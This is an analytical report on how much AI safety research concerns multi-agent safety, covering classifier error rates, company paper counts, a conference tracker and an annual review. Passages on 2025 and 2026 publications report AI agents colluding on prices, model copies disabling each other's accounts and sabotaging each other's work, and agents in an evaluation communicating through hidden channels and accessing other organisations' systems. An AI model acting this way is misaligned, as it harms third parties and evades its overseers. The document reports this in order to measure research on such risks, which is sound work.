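
- *Sensitivity* is the fraction of true multi-agent safety papers that the classifier labels as such.
- *Specificity* is the fraction of all other safety papers that it correctly leaves unlabelled.

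The labelled papers are a mixture of true ones that the classifier found and others that it labelled by mistake. As a fraction of all safety papers, the first group is sensitivity × true share. The second group is the error rate among the other papers, 1 − specificity, times the share that those papers make up, 1 − true share. Adding the two gives

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

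If the true multi-agent share of 10,000 safety papers is 2%, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.99 finds 140 of the 200 multi-agent papers and misses 60. It also wrongly labels 1% of the other 9,800 papers as multi-agent, which is 98 papers. It therefore labels 238 papers as multi-agent, and the observed share is 2.4%.

The 2.4% figure is close to 2% only because the papers labelled by mistake roughly make up for the ones that were missed. Of the 238 labelled papers, 98, or about two in five, are not about multi-agent safety, so the list would give a very misleading picture of what multi-agent safety researchers work on.

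With the same classifier and other true shares, the results would be:

| True share | Observed share | Labelled papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | All |
| 1% | 1.7% | 59% |
| 2% | 2.4% | 41% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 21% |
| 10% | 7.9% | 11% |

This classifier gives a share of 1% even when there are no multi-agent papers. It overstates any true share below about 3.2% and understates any above that. It also understates growth. If the true share rose fivefold, from 1% to 5%, the observed share would rise less than threefold.

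If both error rates are known, one can work backwards:

true share = (observed share − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the example, this gives (0.0238 − 0.01) ÷ 0.69 = 0.02, which matches the true share. But the result depends heavily on the estimate of specificity. With an observed share of 2.38%, lowering specificity by one percentage point, from 0.995 to 0.985, halves the estimated true share from 2.7% to 1.3%. Sensitivity matters less here, since raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 only lowers the estimate from 2.3% to 1.7%.

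Error rates from one set of papers may also be wrong for another. In Roytburg and Miller's test, the safety keywords had a false-positive rate (1 − specificity) of 41.3%. Yet only 12% of the 102,329 papers in their full collection matched any safety or ethics keyword. The false-positive rate in the full collection must therefore have been far below 41.3%, and using that figure in the formula would give a meaningless result.

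Silva and Oduro's classifier labelled 19 of 2,182 papers as multi-agent. With a specificity of 0.99, it would have wrongly labelled about 22 papers, more than it labelled in total, so its specificity for this category was probably above 0.99. Its sensitivity is unknown. If all 19 labels are correct but the classifier found only half of the multi-agent papers, the true share is 1.7%.

### How many papers to check by hand

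None of the five studies set out to measure the share of multi-agent work, and none measured both error rates for it. The 90% figure from Juric and colleagues concerns irrelevant papers among the results and does not measure how many relevant papers the queries missed. Roytburg and Miller checked 120 of their language model's decisions, but all were about papers that had already matched a keyword.

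Silva and Oduro ran a second language model on a sample of papers, and the two models agreed on the broad group of topics for 85% of them. But multi-agent safety and scalable oversight are in the same group, so this figure would not reflect any disagreement about which of the two a paper on debate belongs to. One of the researchers then judged cases where the models disagreed on questions such as whether a paper mentioned social harm. They acknowledge that this cannot catch mistakes that both models made.

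To correct a count, someone needs to read both papers the classifier labelled and papers it didn't. In the example with 10,000 papers, they could read all 238 labelled papers to find the 140 that belong, then read a random sample of the 9,762 unlabelled papers to estimate how many the classifier missed. The sample has to be large because only about six in every 1,000 unlabelled papers are about multi-agent safety.

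Suppose researchers read 300 unlabelled papers and find two missed papers. The best estimate of the true share is 2.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 3.7%. If they read 1,000 and find six, the estimate is 2.0% and the interval is 1.7% to 2.7%. For a share near 2%, a reasonable minimum is therefore to read about 1,000 unlabelled papers and all the labelled ones. A sample of 100, a common size for this kind of check, would most likely contain one missed paper or none.

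The classifier saves less work than one might expect. Reading the same number of papers, 1,238, at random would turn up about 25 on multi-agent safety and give an interval of roughly 1.4% to 3.0%. It would help more to sample unlabelled papers that contain words such as "agents", "game" or "collusion" at a higher rate than the rest, then weight the results to allow for this.

Sampling may not be necessary for a field as small as Silva and Oduro's. At three minutes per paper, one person could apply the four tests to all 2,182 papers in about 109 hours.

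## Papers from three AI companies, 2022 to 2024

Conference studies mix university and company papers, so they show little about what the developers of the most advanced AI systems work on. In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, counted safety papers from three of those developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. None of the 80 papers they found was mainly about multi-agent safety.

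### How they found and sorted the papers

Delaney and colleagues first reviewed existing research agendas, including ARCHES, and consulted experts. From these they drew up eleven categories of technical research into "safe AI development". A paper had to meet three criteria to enter the count:

1. One of the three companies published it on its website, or its first author listed one of them as an affiliation.
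2. It appeared between January 2022 and July 2024.
3. It was relevant to safe AI development, judging by the title and abstract and, in doubtful cases, the rest of the paper.

They went through the companies' websites by hand. They also searched a preprint server (where researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication) for papers whose first author was from one of the companies and whose title contained certain safety terms. They put each paper in the single category that fitted it best and used a language model to check their choices.

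| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (better ways to train systems on people's judgements) | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations (testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies) | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design (building systems that are safe for reasons one can prove or explain) | 2 | 3% |
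| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment (building simple systems that misbehave, in order to study them) | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | 0% |

The four largest categories contain 69 of the 80 papers, or 86%.

Delaney and colleagues define multi-agent safety as understanding and reducing risks from interactions between AI systems, which is close to the middle rule. They classify debate as a way of enhancing human feedback, and Delaney has said that they put a paper on prover-verifier games in the same category. In these games, one model learns to write solutions that another can check. That paper involves several systems and has a safety aim, so the count under the broad rule would probably be at least one of the 80 papers (1.3%) rather than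 zero.

### Why zero is too low

Delaney and colleagues warn that the zero understates what the companies do. They name several relevant DeepMind works that the search missed, including both editions of Melting Pot, a review of cooperation among learning agents, and research on norms. They say these were missed because the first author was not at DeepMind, DeepMind's website did not link to the paper, or the title lacked the search terms, as with "Melting Pot 2.0". The first Melting Pot paper also came out in 2021, before the period began.

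A paper that DeepMind's website did not link to could be included only if it had both a DeepMind first author and a safety term in its title. These criteria are hard for multi-agent research to meet because it often comes from collaborations and has titles about games or cooperation. DeepMind's game theory and multi-agent team also did not describe its work in terms of safety.

Four of the DeepMind-related papers that Delaney and colleagues mention fall within the period. Including all four would raise the share from zero to 4.8% (4 of 84), but that is a generous count because papers must also be relevant to safe AI development, and Melting Pot, at least, has no stated safety aim.

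Correcting only one category would also be unfair. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the count, Arthur Conmy wrote that the data missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability research from the period. He listed three papers that clearly belonged and two more that would belong if the category were as wide as the one for human feedback. Delaney replied that both search strategies had missed most of them, and declined to add them because adding papers afterward would treat the companies inconsistently. The decision was reasonable, but the search had missed papers even in a field with a distinctive vocabulary and a clear connection to safety.

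The first-author rule misses many papers from companies whose staff often join projects led by others. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a later analysis of conference papers, lists Google DeepMind as the lead organisation on 42 safety papers and as an affiliation on 107, so counting only the papers it led would miss about three in five. The rule would also exclude the multi-agent risk report by Hammond and colleagues from DeepMind's count, because Hammond is at the Cooperative AI Foundation, even though several co-authors work at DeepMind.

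Chance could also produce a zero. If each of the 80 papers had a 0.9% chance of being about multi-agent safety, the share Silva and Oduro found at conferences, the count would be zero about half the time. With a 2% chance it would be zero about one time in five, and with a 5% chance about one time in sixty. So the result is good evidence against a large share of papers labelled mainly as multi-agent safety, but it doesn't show that the companies did less of this work than other researchers.

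### The corrected version

Delaney and colleagues first reported 61 papers, then corrected the count to 80 after finding that a coding error had excluded some relevant ones. The corrected version has two empty categories instead of three.

The correction almost certainly left the multi-agent figure unchanged at zero. Restoring missing papers could not have lowered the figure, so it was also zero before, unless Delaney and colleagues also moved a multi-agent paper to another category. Other categories did change. In one passage of the corrected version, they still write that Anthropic produced 12 of 17 interpretability papers, although their table has 19. The 17 is probably left over from the first version.

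Small counts are vulnerable to errors like this one. A fault in the code hid nearly a quarter of the final set, and nobody could have seen this from the percentages.

### What companies stand to gain

Companies keep some safety research private, for example to avoid helping attackers or competitors. Delaney and colleagues therefore also considered how much companies would gain from each kind of research, published or not, by looking at three incentives.

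People know which company made an AI system that causes harm on its own, but it may be unclear whom to blame when several systems cause harm by interacting. If the two purchasing agents let the mill's discount lapse, for instance, each developer could blame the other. Such failures therefore damage a company's reputation less, so it has less reason to prevent them.

**Regulation.** The same uncertainty makes it difficult to write effective rules, so companies feel less legal pressure to study the problem.

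**Usefulness.** This incentive works in the other direction. As companies sell more agents, customers will want agents that can deal with other agents.

Delaney and colleagues add that research on interactions may require rival developers to test their systems together, which could raise antitrust concerns, expose trade secrets and take a lot of coordination. But they note that companies already cooperate on safety through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

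They left the values of staff and leaders out of the analysis because it is unclear how those values affect the choice of research topics. But they mention that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, and take this as a sign that company leaders cared more about multi-agent risks than the publications suggested.

Multi-agent safety, model organisms and safety by design each had few or no papers, and Delaney and colleagues did not expect the companies' incentives to strengthen much. They predicted that these areas "may be slow to progress without funding or efforts" from governments, civil society, philanthropists or academia. Later in the report, they were somewhat more hopeful about multi-agent safety because they expected it to become more relevant to companies as agents spread, though the problem of blame might remain.

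The argument about blame is sound for agents from different developers but weak when all the agents come from one company. If two copies of the same company's model sabotage each other on a customer's server, there is only one developer to blame. By this reasoning, companies should study groups of their own agents well before they study interactions between their agents and a rival's.

### What the companies published next

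Nobody seems to have repeated the count with the same categories for 2025 or 2026. The closest is *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, which covers 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, up to 2025. A language model classified each item by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. The paper gives a share for safety as a whole but not for any topic within it.

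The remaining test of the prediction is individual publications, and Google DeepMind has produced two clear examples. *Virtual Agent Economies*, published in September 2025, discusses markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Its concerns include selfish agents that learn to exploit weaknesses in others, and agents that come to favour members of their own group. It also warns that older methods for coordinating a few agents may fail when a large part of humanity has personal assistants and even more agents operate independently.

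In December, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) published *Distributional AGI Safety*, which considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear. They think it could be a "patchwork" of less capable agents, whereas most safety methods assume a single system. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might have a second search for company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyze them. The group could do something that none of its members could do alone, and a developer testing each agent separately would not notice.

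Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: the design of the market where agents deal with each other, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. In the first layer, agents would trade in an environment cut off from the open internet and real financial systems, and a person would check their outputs before they could affect the outside world. All five authors are at Google DeepMind. The paper would meet the criteria of the 2024 count except for its date, and would most obviously belong in the "multi-agent safety" category.

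Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, posted in August 2026, includes a pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still colluded without any direct communication, using a public list to match prices to the penny.

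In another experiment, Anthropic had three copies of the same model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

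The same post supports what Delaney and colleagues wrote about usefulness. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the agents with the forum also processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of their finds were in code the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code both groups searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. Anthropic expects coordinated groups to become the better method, so it has a commercial reason to learn how they fail.

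A fourth publication, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues), tests teams of models that each had safety training. It appeared on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2026.

| Publication | Company | Would it enter a count under the 2024 rules, with later dates? |
|---|---|---|
| *Virtual Agent Economies* | Google DeepMind | Uncertain, since the title has no obvious safety term |
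| Tomašev and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues | Anthropic | Probably, through the company's website |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Only if a web post counts as a paper |

OpenAI seems to have published no comparable research paper. It has publicly reported that in 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, its models communicated through unauthorised channels and gained access to other organisations' systems.

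The share for 2025 and 2026 is therefore above zero, but it could still be small. The original 80 papers cover 31 months, about 2.6 a month. At that rate, the three companies would have published another 67 between August 2024 and September 2026, and four multi-agent publications would be 6% of them. If the companies' safety output doubled, four would be 3%. These percentages are rough because a full search would probably find more multi-agent work and the growth in total output is unknown.

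The four publications all date from September 2025 or later, more than a year after the original count ends. The prediction that this work would be "slow to progress" therefore fits the first year, but fits the period since then less well. The publications cannot show whether companies needed outside support, because such support existed throughout. For example, a charity led the report by Hammond and colleagues, and company researchers contributed to it.

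Companies' incentives have probably changed as well. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how, during the OpenAI incident, an agent used file names to set up a hidden message board with other agents while they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue. All the agents were OpenAI's, so there was little doubt which developer was responsible. Incidents like this give a company a strong reputational reason to study how its own agents behave together.

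They do much less for research on agents from competing developers, where blame is still hard to assign. Anthropic's pricing and programming experiments used its own models, and the company acknowledges that real-world agents will presumably come from several developers and behave less alike. The DeepMind papers consider markets with many different owners, but a company can propose such a market without a rival handing over its model for testing.

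## Papers at three machine-learning conferences, 2019 to 2026

Three companies publish too few safety papers for a precise estimate of a rare topic's share. The big machine-learning conferences provide a much larger sample because they accept thousands of papers a year from companies and universities. The AI Safety Research Tracker is a public dataset of the papers accepted at three of them, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to mid-2026.

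*How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports the tracker's main results. A language model classified 55,794 papers and labelled 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety. It labelled 45 of those as multi-agent safety, which is 1.9% of the safety papers and 0.08% of all papers.

### How the model sorted the papers

The model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each paper's title and abstract and sorted the papers in two steps. It first put each paper in one of four classes:

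- AI safety, meaning work on the most advanced systems and on misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains, such as interpretability or multi-agent safety, and scored how central safety was to the paper.

The order of these steps matters for multi-agent work because only safety papers get a subdomain. Suppose a paper proposes a way for two purchasing agents to agree on a discount. The paper could count as multi-agent safety if its abstract says the method prevents harm from AI systems. If the abstract mentions only saving money, the paper probably goes under general capabilities and never reaches the second step. The first step is therefore much like the safety-aim test, except that it relies on less text because the safety-aim test also allows the introduction.

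The developers call the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes "inherently fuzzy", and it separates some closely related fields. For example, interpretability is a safety subdomain while explainable AI belongs to another class, although researchers in both try to explain why a model behaves as it does.

Their post names the subdomains but doesn't define them. "Multi-agent safety" may or may not include a team of agents that serves one company, so the 45 papers could fit either the narrow rule or the middle one. The developers have published their prompts, the data and the model's reasoning for every safety paper. At three minutes per paper, one person could apply the four tests to all 45 in a little over two hours.

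### Multi-agent safety among the 17 subdomains

| Subdomain | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
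| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% |

Interpretability has nearly 15 times as many papers as multi-agent safety, and alignment training has ten times as many. But multi-agent safety ranks in the middle, ninth of the 17 subdomains. The six largest contain 89% of the papers, and the other eleven share the remaining 267. A low share is therefore normal for a topic outside the six largest, and the table provides no evidence that conference authors avoid multi-agent problems more than they avoid control, for example.

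The ranking depends on how finely the developers divided the field. They could reasonably have merged adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards into one subdomain of 783 papers, which would have been the largest. But merging other subdomains wouldn't change the 1.9% share, so it is more informative than the rank.

The result is also compatible with that of Delaney and colleagues, who found no papers on multi-agent safety at three AI companies. If the true share is near 2%, they could have found none by chance.

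Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that research focused "primarily" on one AI system serving one human stakeholder, which they call single/single delegation. The tracker's data support this, even though its developers didn't count papers about several stakeholders. Most of the 2,328 papers could fall outside single/single delegation only if nearly half of the papers with other labels (about 1,120) involved several AI systems or several stakeholders. But interpretability, adversarial robustness and safeguards account for 1,154 papers, and most work on those topics examines or protects one model at a time.

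### Where safety ends and ordinary training begins

The second-largest subdomain, alignment training, shows how much the denominator could change. It presumably includes a lot of work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF, and most chatbot developers now use it. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates RLHF's growth from the number of preprints, which rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to RLHF having "stopped being a safety topic".

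The tracker has only 457 papers on alignment training over eight years. Preprints and conference papers aren't directly comparable, but the model probably classified many RLHF papers as general capabilities. A broader classifier might have counted another 1,000 papers as safety, which would lower the multi-agent share to 1.4%. Excluding all 457 would raise it to 2.4%.

### Growth since 2020

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives yearly figures for safety as a whole but only all-year totals for its subdomains. The tracker's website plots the subdomains year by year. The last column below shows how the 45 multi-agent papers would be distributed across the years if their share of safety papers were constant.

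| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Multi-agent papers at a constant 1.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 0.5 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 7.2 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 14.4 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 19.3 |

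The number of multi-agent papers has almost certainly grown. There have been 45 to date, and if even half of them were from before 2023, they would make up a fifth of the 114 safety papers from those years. That is very unlikely, especially since adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022.

Yearly figures from before 2023 say little about whether the share of multi-agent papers has grown, because a single paper could change them substantially. One multi-agent paper in 2020, for example, would be 3.8% of that year's safety papers. It makes more sense to compare everything up to 2024 with 2025 and 2026. If the share had stayed constant, about 11 of the 45 multi-agent papers would come from the earlier period. There would be only about a 2% chance of five or fewer coming from that period, so a number that low would be good evidence that the share rose.

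The totals also limit how high the recent share can be. If all 45 papers were from 2025 and 2026, they would be 2.6% of the safety papers from those two years, or 4.5% of 2026's if all were from that year. So multi-agent safety cannot have become a major topic at these conferences by mid-2026 unless the model missed many of the papers on it.

Silva and Oduro's lower result is another reason to look at 2026 separately. They used similar methods but found a share of 0.9%, less than half the tracker's. Their data ended in 2025, whereas 43% of the tracker's safety papers are from 2026. If the tracker's share up to 2025 was also 0.9%, about 12 of its multi-agent papers would be from those years and 33 from 2026. The 2026 share would be 3.3%, almost four times the earlier share.

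The jump could be real, since companies began to deploy many more agents, or nothing may have changed and the two teams just defined multi-agent safety differently. The number of multi-agent papers in the tracker up to 2025 can distinguish these explanations. About 12 would suggest a real increase, while about 26 would suggest a difference in method.

### The missing NeurIPS papers

The developers published their results before NeurIPS chose its 2026 papers. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set 24 September as the date for notifying authors of decisions, and the tracker doesn't seem to have added the new papers by early October.

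The gap is large. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 main-track papers in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). That was 43% of the tracker's total for the year. If NeurIPS accepts as many in 2026, and 8.3% are about safety, as at the other two conferences, the tracker will gain about 440 safety papers.

At the current share, eight or nine of the new safety papers would be about multi-agent safety. Raising the overall share to 3% would take about 38, or nearly 9% of the new safety papers. The update could therefore change the 2026 share a lot, but it is unlikely to change the eight-year share much.

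### Multi-agent papers under other labels

The tracker assigns each safety paper to only one subdomain, so some multi-agent work is probably listed under other headings, as in Silva and Oduro's count. A paper on gradual disempowerment, for example, could go under policy and governance or under strategy and forecasting, and one on pluralistic alignment could go under alignment training.

*Colosseum* (2026), a preprint about auditing groups of language-model agents, is hard to assign to one subdomain. It studies agents that are supposed to cooperate but may collude because some have hidden objectives, such as ones trained into the model. It could fit under multi-agent safety because of the collusion, or under scheming and deception because of the hidden objectives. The preprint lists scheming between agents as a kind of multi-agent risk, alongside conflict, miscoordination, collusion and network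 effects. In the tracker, scheming and multi-agent safety are separate subdomains, so a paper like this can count towards only one.

Other multi-agent papers probably don't belong in the safety class. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, which the computer science bibliography dblp lists among the papers at ICML 2025, may be one of them. Zero-shot coordination means working well with a partner that an agent has never trained with. Jaques, one of the paper's authors, also works on the safety of language models, but the title is about how well agents cooperate and mentions no harm. Unless the abstract gives a safety reason, the safety-aim test would put the paper in general capabilities, as it would Melting Pot.

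*Cooperate or Collapse*, by Piatti, Jin and colleagues, is harder to classify. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) cites it from the proceedings of NeurIPS 2024. Hammond and colleagues use its fishing-lake experiment to illustrate conflict. Depending on a few sentences in the abstract, a reader could classify it as a safety paper, because the agents destroy something that people depend on, or as a study of how well language models plan and negotiate.

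The research question is older than the tracker. At NeurIPS in 2017, Pérolat, Leibo and colleagues presented a model of learning agents that draw on a common resource, under a title that used the term "multi-agent reinforcement learning". If similar papers later framed the same problem as one of safety, the tracker would show growth in multi-agent safety that came partly from a change of vocabulary.

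### How far the 45 could be wrong

Even a low error rate in the first step could change the share substantially, because the model put 53,466 papers outside the safety class. If one in 1,000 of them is about multi-agent safety, the model missed 53 such papers, more than the 45 it found. Adding them to both the numerator and the denominator would raise the share to 4.1%.

In the second step, the model assigned 2,283 safety papers to other subdomains. If 2% of those are mainly about multi-agent safety, the model missed another 46. Including both kinds of missed papers would triple the share, to 6.0%. These error rates are hypothetical, and the developers' post reports no error rates for the topic labels, but they are low enough to be realistic.

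False positives would instead inflate the observed share. If the second step had a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.99, the observed 1.9% would correspond to a true share of 1.4%, and only about half of the 45 papers would be labeled correctly. With a specificity of 0.995, the estimated true share would be 2.1%.

At the rate above, a random sample of 1,000 of the 53,466 papers would contain only one missed paper, so a targeted search for words such as "collusion" is even more useful here than for Silva and Oduro's smaller set.

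### Work outside the three conferences

The tracker covers only the conferences' main proceedings, so it excludes workshops, where a new topic often appears first. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, for example, was a workshop paper.

NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for 2026, in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. Twelve of the 48 in Sydney have "agent" or "agentic" in their titles. Most of these titles refer to particular uses, such as health care or biology, or to the agents' abilities. The third workshop on "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond" and the first on "Meta Agents: Managing Agents that Manage Agents" look more relevant to multi-agent safety. The tracker would not include papers from either workshop unless they also appeared at one of the main conferences.

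Preprints are a larger omission. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former quantitative trader built a database of close to 4,000 safety papers, mostly preprints. He began with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used a language model to keep those clearly about AI safety. The tracker has 2,319 safety papers from 2020 onwards. Even if the database includes all of them, nearly 1,700 of its papers are missing from the tracker.

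It is unclear whether including preprints would raise or lower the multi-agent share. No figure has been published for the topic's share of the database. Like Toner and Acharya's map, the database relies on citations, so it could easily miss papers on bargaining. Its creator acknowledges that his method favours papers related to the ones he started with.

Including specialist conferences would more clearly raise the share. AAMAS and the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, which publishes work on game theory, auctions and market design, would probably add proportionally more multi-agent safety papers than papers on interpretability or adversarial robustness. If these and similar venues contributed 100 multi-agent safety papers and 400 other safety papers, for instance, the tracker's share would rise from 1.9% to 5.1%.

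### Whose research the tracker measures

The tracker's developers found ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders for about 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a tie, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 that they could check. Their search missed some ties, including an estimated 10% of affiliations, but far too few to explain the decline.

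Most of the growth in safety papers therefore came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. The developers say their analysis shows how AI safety is becoming part of AI research in general, and that the analysis shouldn't be read as a study of the whole safety field. This matters because the claims from 2020 were about a much smaller group of people. If the dedicated organisations put a tenth of their effort into multi-agent safety while everyone else studied jailbreaks and interpretability, the overall share could still be close to 2%.

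The tracker's data would allow a separate calculation for the 600 papers with a known tie. At the average share, about 12 of them would be on multi-agent safety. Twelve papers would be enough to show whether the dedicated organisations differ greatly from everyone else, but too few to measure a trend.

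## Annual reviews of technical AI safety

An annual list of safety research by Arb Research, a research consultancy, gives a better picture of the dedicated safety field than the conference tracker does. The third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), added a top-level section called "Multi-agent first". Its 62 entries make up about 8% of the list, more than four times the tracker's share of 1.9%. Much of the difference comes from how the editors arranged the list.

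### How the editors compile the list

The review divides the field into agendas, meaning lines of research that share methods, aims or leading figures. For each agenda, the editors list recent papers and posts, name some of the people involved and usually estimate how many work on it. They call the review shallow because they are not specialists in most of the field and spent only about two hours on each agenda.

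According to Shallow Review's *Methodology*, the 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. The editors collected preprints with "AI safety", "AI alignment" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. They used a language model to filter the links and suggest an agenda for each. It made systematic omissions, so they went through the remaining links by hand and reclassified them. They kept 700 to 800 of about 3,300 candidates, then asked ten friends to review the draft and 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

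This method finds some work that the conference counts miss, including forum posts. It can also pick up a paper on bargaining that uses no safety vocabulary, if one of the 120 researchers wrote it. The same paper by an economist the editors don't know would probably be left out. The editors also exclude policy, strategy, misuse and "indirect risk", which removes some work on structural risk.

### The six multi-agent agendas

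Shallow Review's *Multi-agent first* divides the section's 62 entries among six agendas. The last column gives the editors' staffing estimates.

| Agenda | What it covers | Entries | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning to context | Fitting AI to roles in human practices and institutions, instead of to separate goals or rules | 8 | 5 |
| Aligning to the social contract | Deriving an AI system's values from civic principles | 8 | 5–10 |
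| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Game theory about how AI agents behave, individually and in groups | 12 | 10 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Ways to design, test and audit systems of several agents | 12 | 10–15 |
| Aligned to who? | Taking account of people's different values and cultures | 9 | 5–15 |
| Aligning what? | Treating markets, institutions or the drives within one AI system as things to align | 13 | 5–10 |
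| Total | | 62 | 40–65 |

The heading covers much more than multi-agent safety. It includes work on AI systems that fit their role in a hospital or follow principles that citizens could accept, and such systems may never interact with another AI system. "Aligning what?" also includes conflicts inside a single system. Only the two agendas on multiple AIs clearly match the usual meaning of "multi-agent", and they have 24 entries in total.

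*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives the length of its full list as about 700 links in one place and about 800 in another, so the section's share is 7.8% to 8.9%. The counts beside each agenda add up to 772, excluding 54 in a separate section on AI companies. Out of 772, the section accounts for 8.0%, and the two agendas on multiple AIs account for 3.1%.

These percentages depend heavily on how many agendas the editors created. The 772 entries are divided into 74 agendas, and the six multi-agent ones are 8.1% of those, almost the same as their share of the entries. The match is partly luck, since agendas range from 2 entries to 57. But the editors spent about the same time on each agenda, so they could list every paper in an agenda that had only a dozen, while for red-teaming they must have had many more papers to choose from than the 57 they listed. Dividing a topic into more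 agendas therefore tends to raise its share of the list, even without any more research on it.

### Repeats and mistakes

The editors deliberately let one work appear under several agendas. This avoids the main problem with single-label classification, but it means that adding up the entries counts some papers twice. Three papers appear twice within "Multi-agent first":

- *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, under context and the social contract
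- *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, under the social contract and theory for multiple AIs
- *Distributional AGI Safety*, the paper by Tomašev and colleagues, under tools for multiple AIs and "Aligning what?"

The section therefore has at most 59 different works. The rest of the list has repeats too. *Agentic Misalignment*, a paper on whether language models could act as insider threats, appears in the section on Anthropic, under evaluations of scheming, and twice under red-teaming. Removing repeats from the whole list would lower both the multi-agent count and the total, so the multi-agent share would probably change little.

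Some entries are also oddly placed. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* appears under the social contract, although its title has nothing to do with civic principles. The editors also list it under methods for guiding a model during its first stage of training, which seems a better fit. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* date from 2024, before the period the review covers.

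A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose work the review lists as a separate agenda, pointed out a more serious mistake. All three papers under that agenda had correct links but invented titles, and one critique had an invented title and no real link. The commenter suspected that a language model had made up the titles. The error does not affect the multi-agent section, but it shows that the checking by hand was incomplete.

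### A recount under the three rules

The narrow, middle and broad rules require someone to read each paper's title, abstract and introduction. The recount below is quicker because it uses only the titles, the agenda descriptions and what earlier sections have established about particular papers. It covers 54 of the 62 entries (51 different works). As before, a doubtful case counts as a no, and the last two columns show the result if every doubtful case counted as a yes.

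| Rule | Clear passes | Share of 772 | With doubtful cases | Share of 772 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3 | 0.4% | 25 | 3.2% |
| Middle | 5 | 0.6% | 26 | 3.4% |
| Broad | 14 | 1.8% | 41 | 5.3% |

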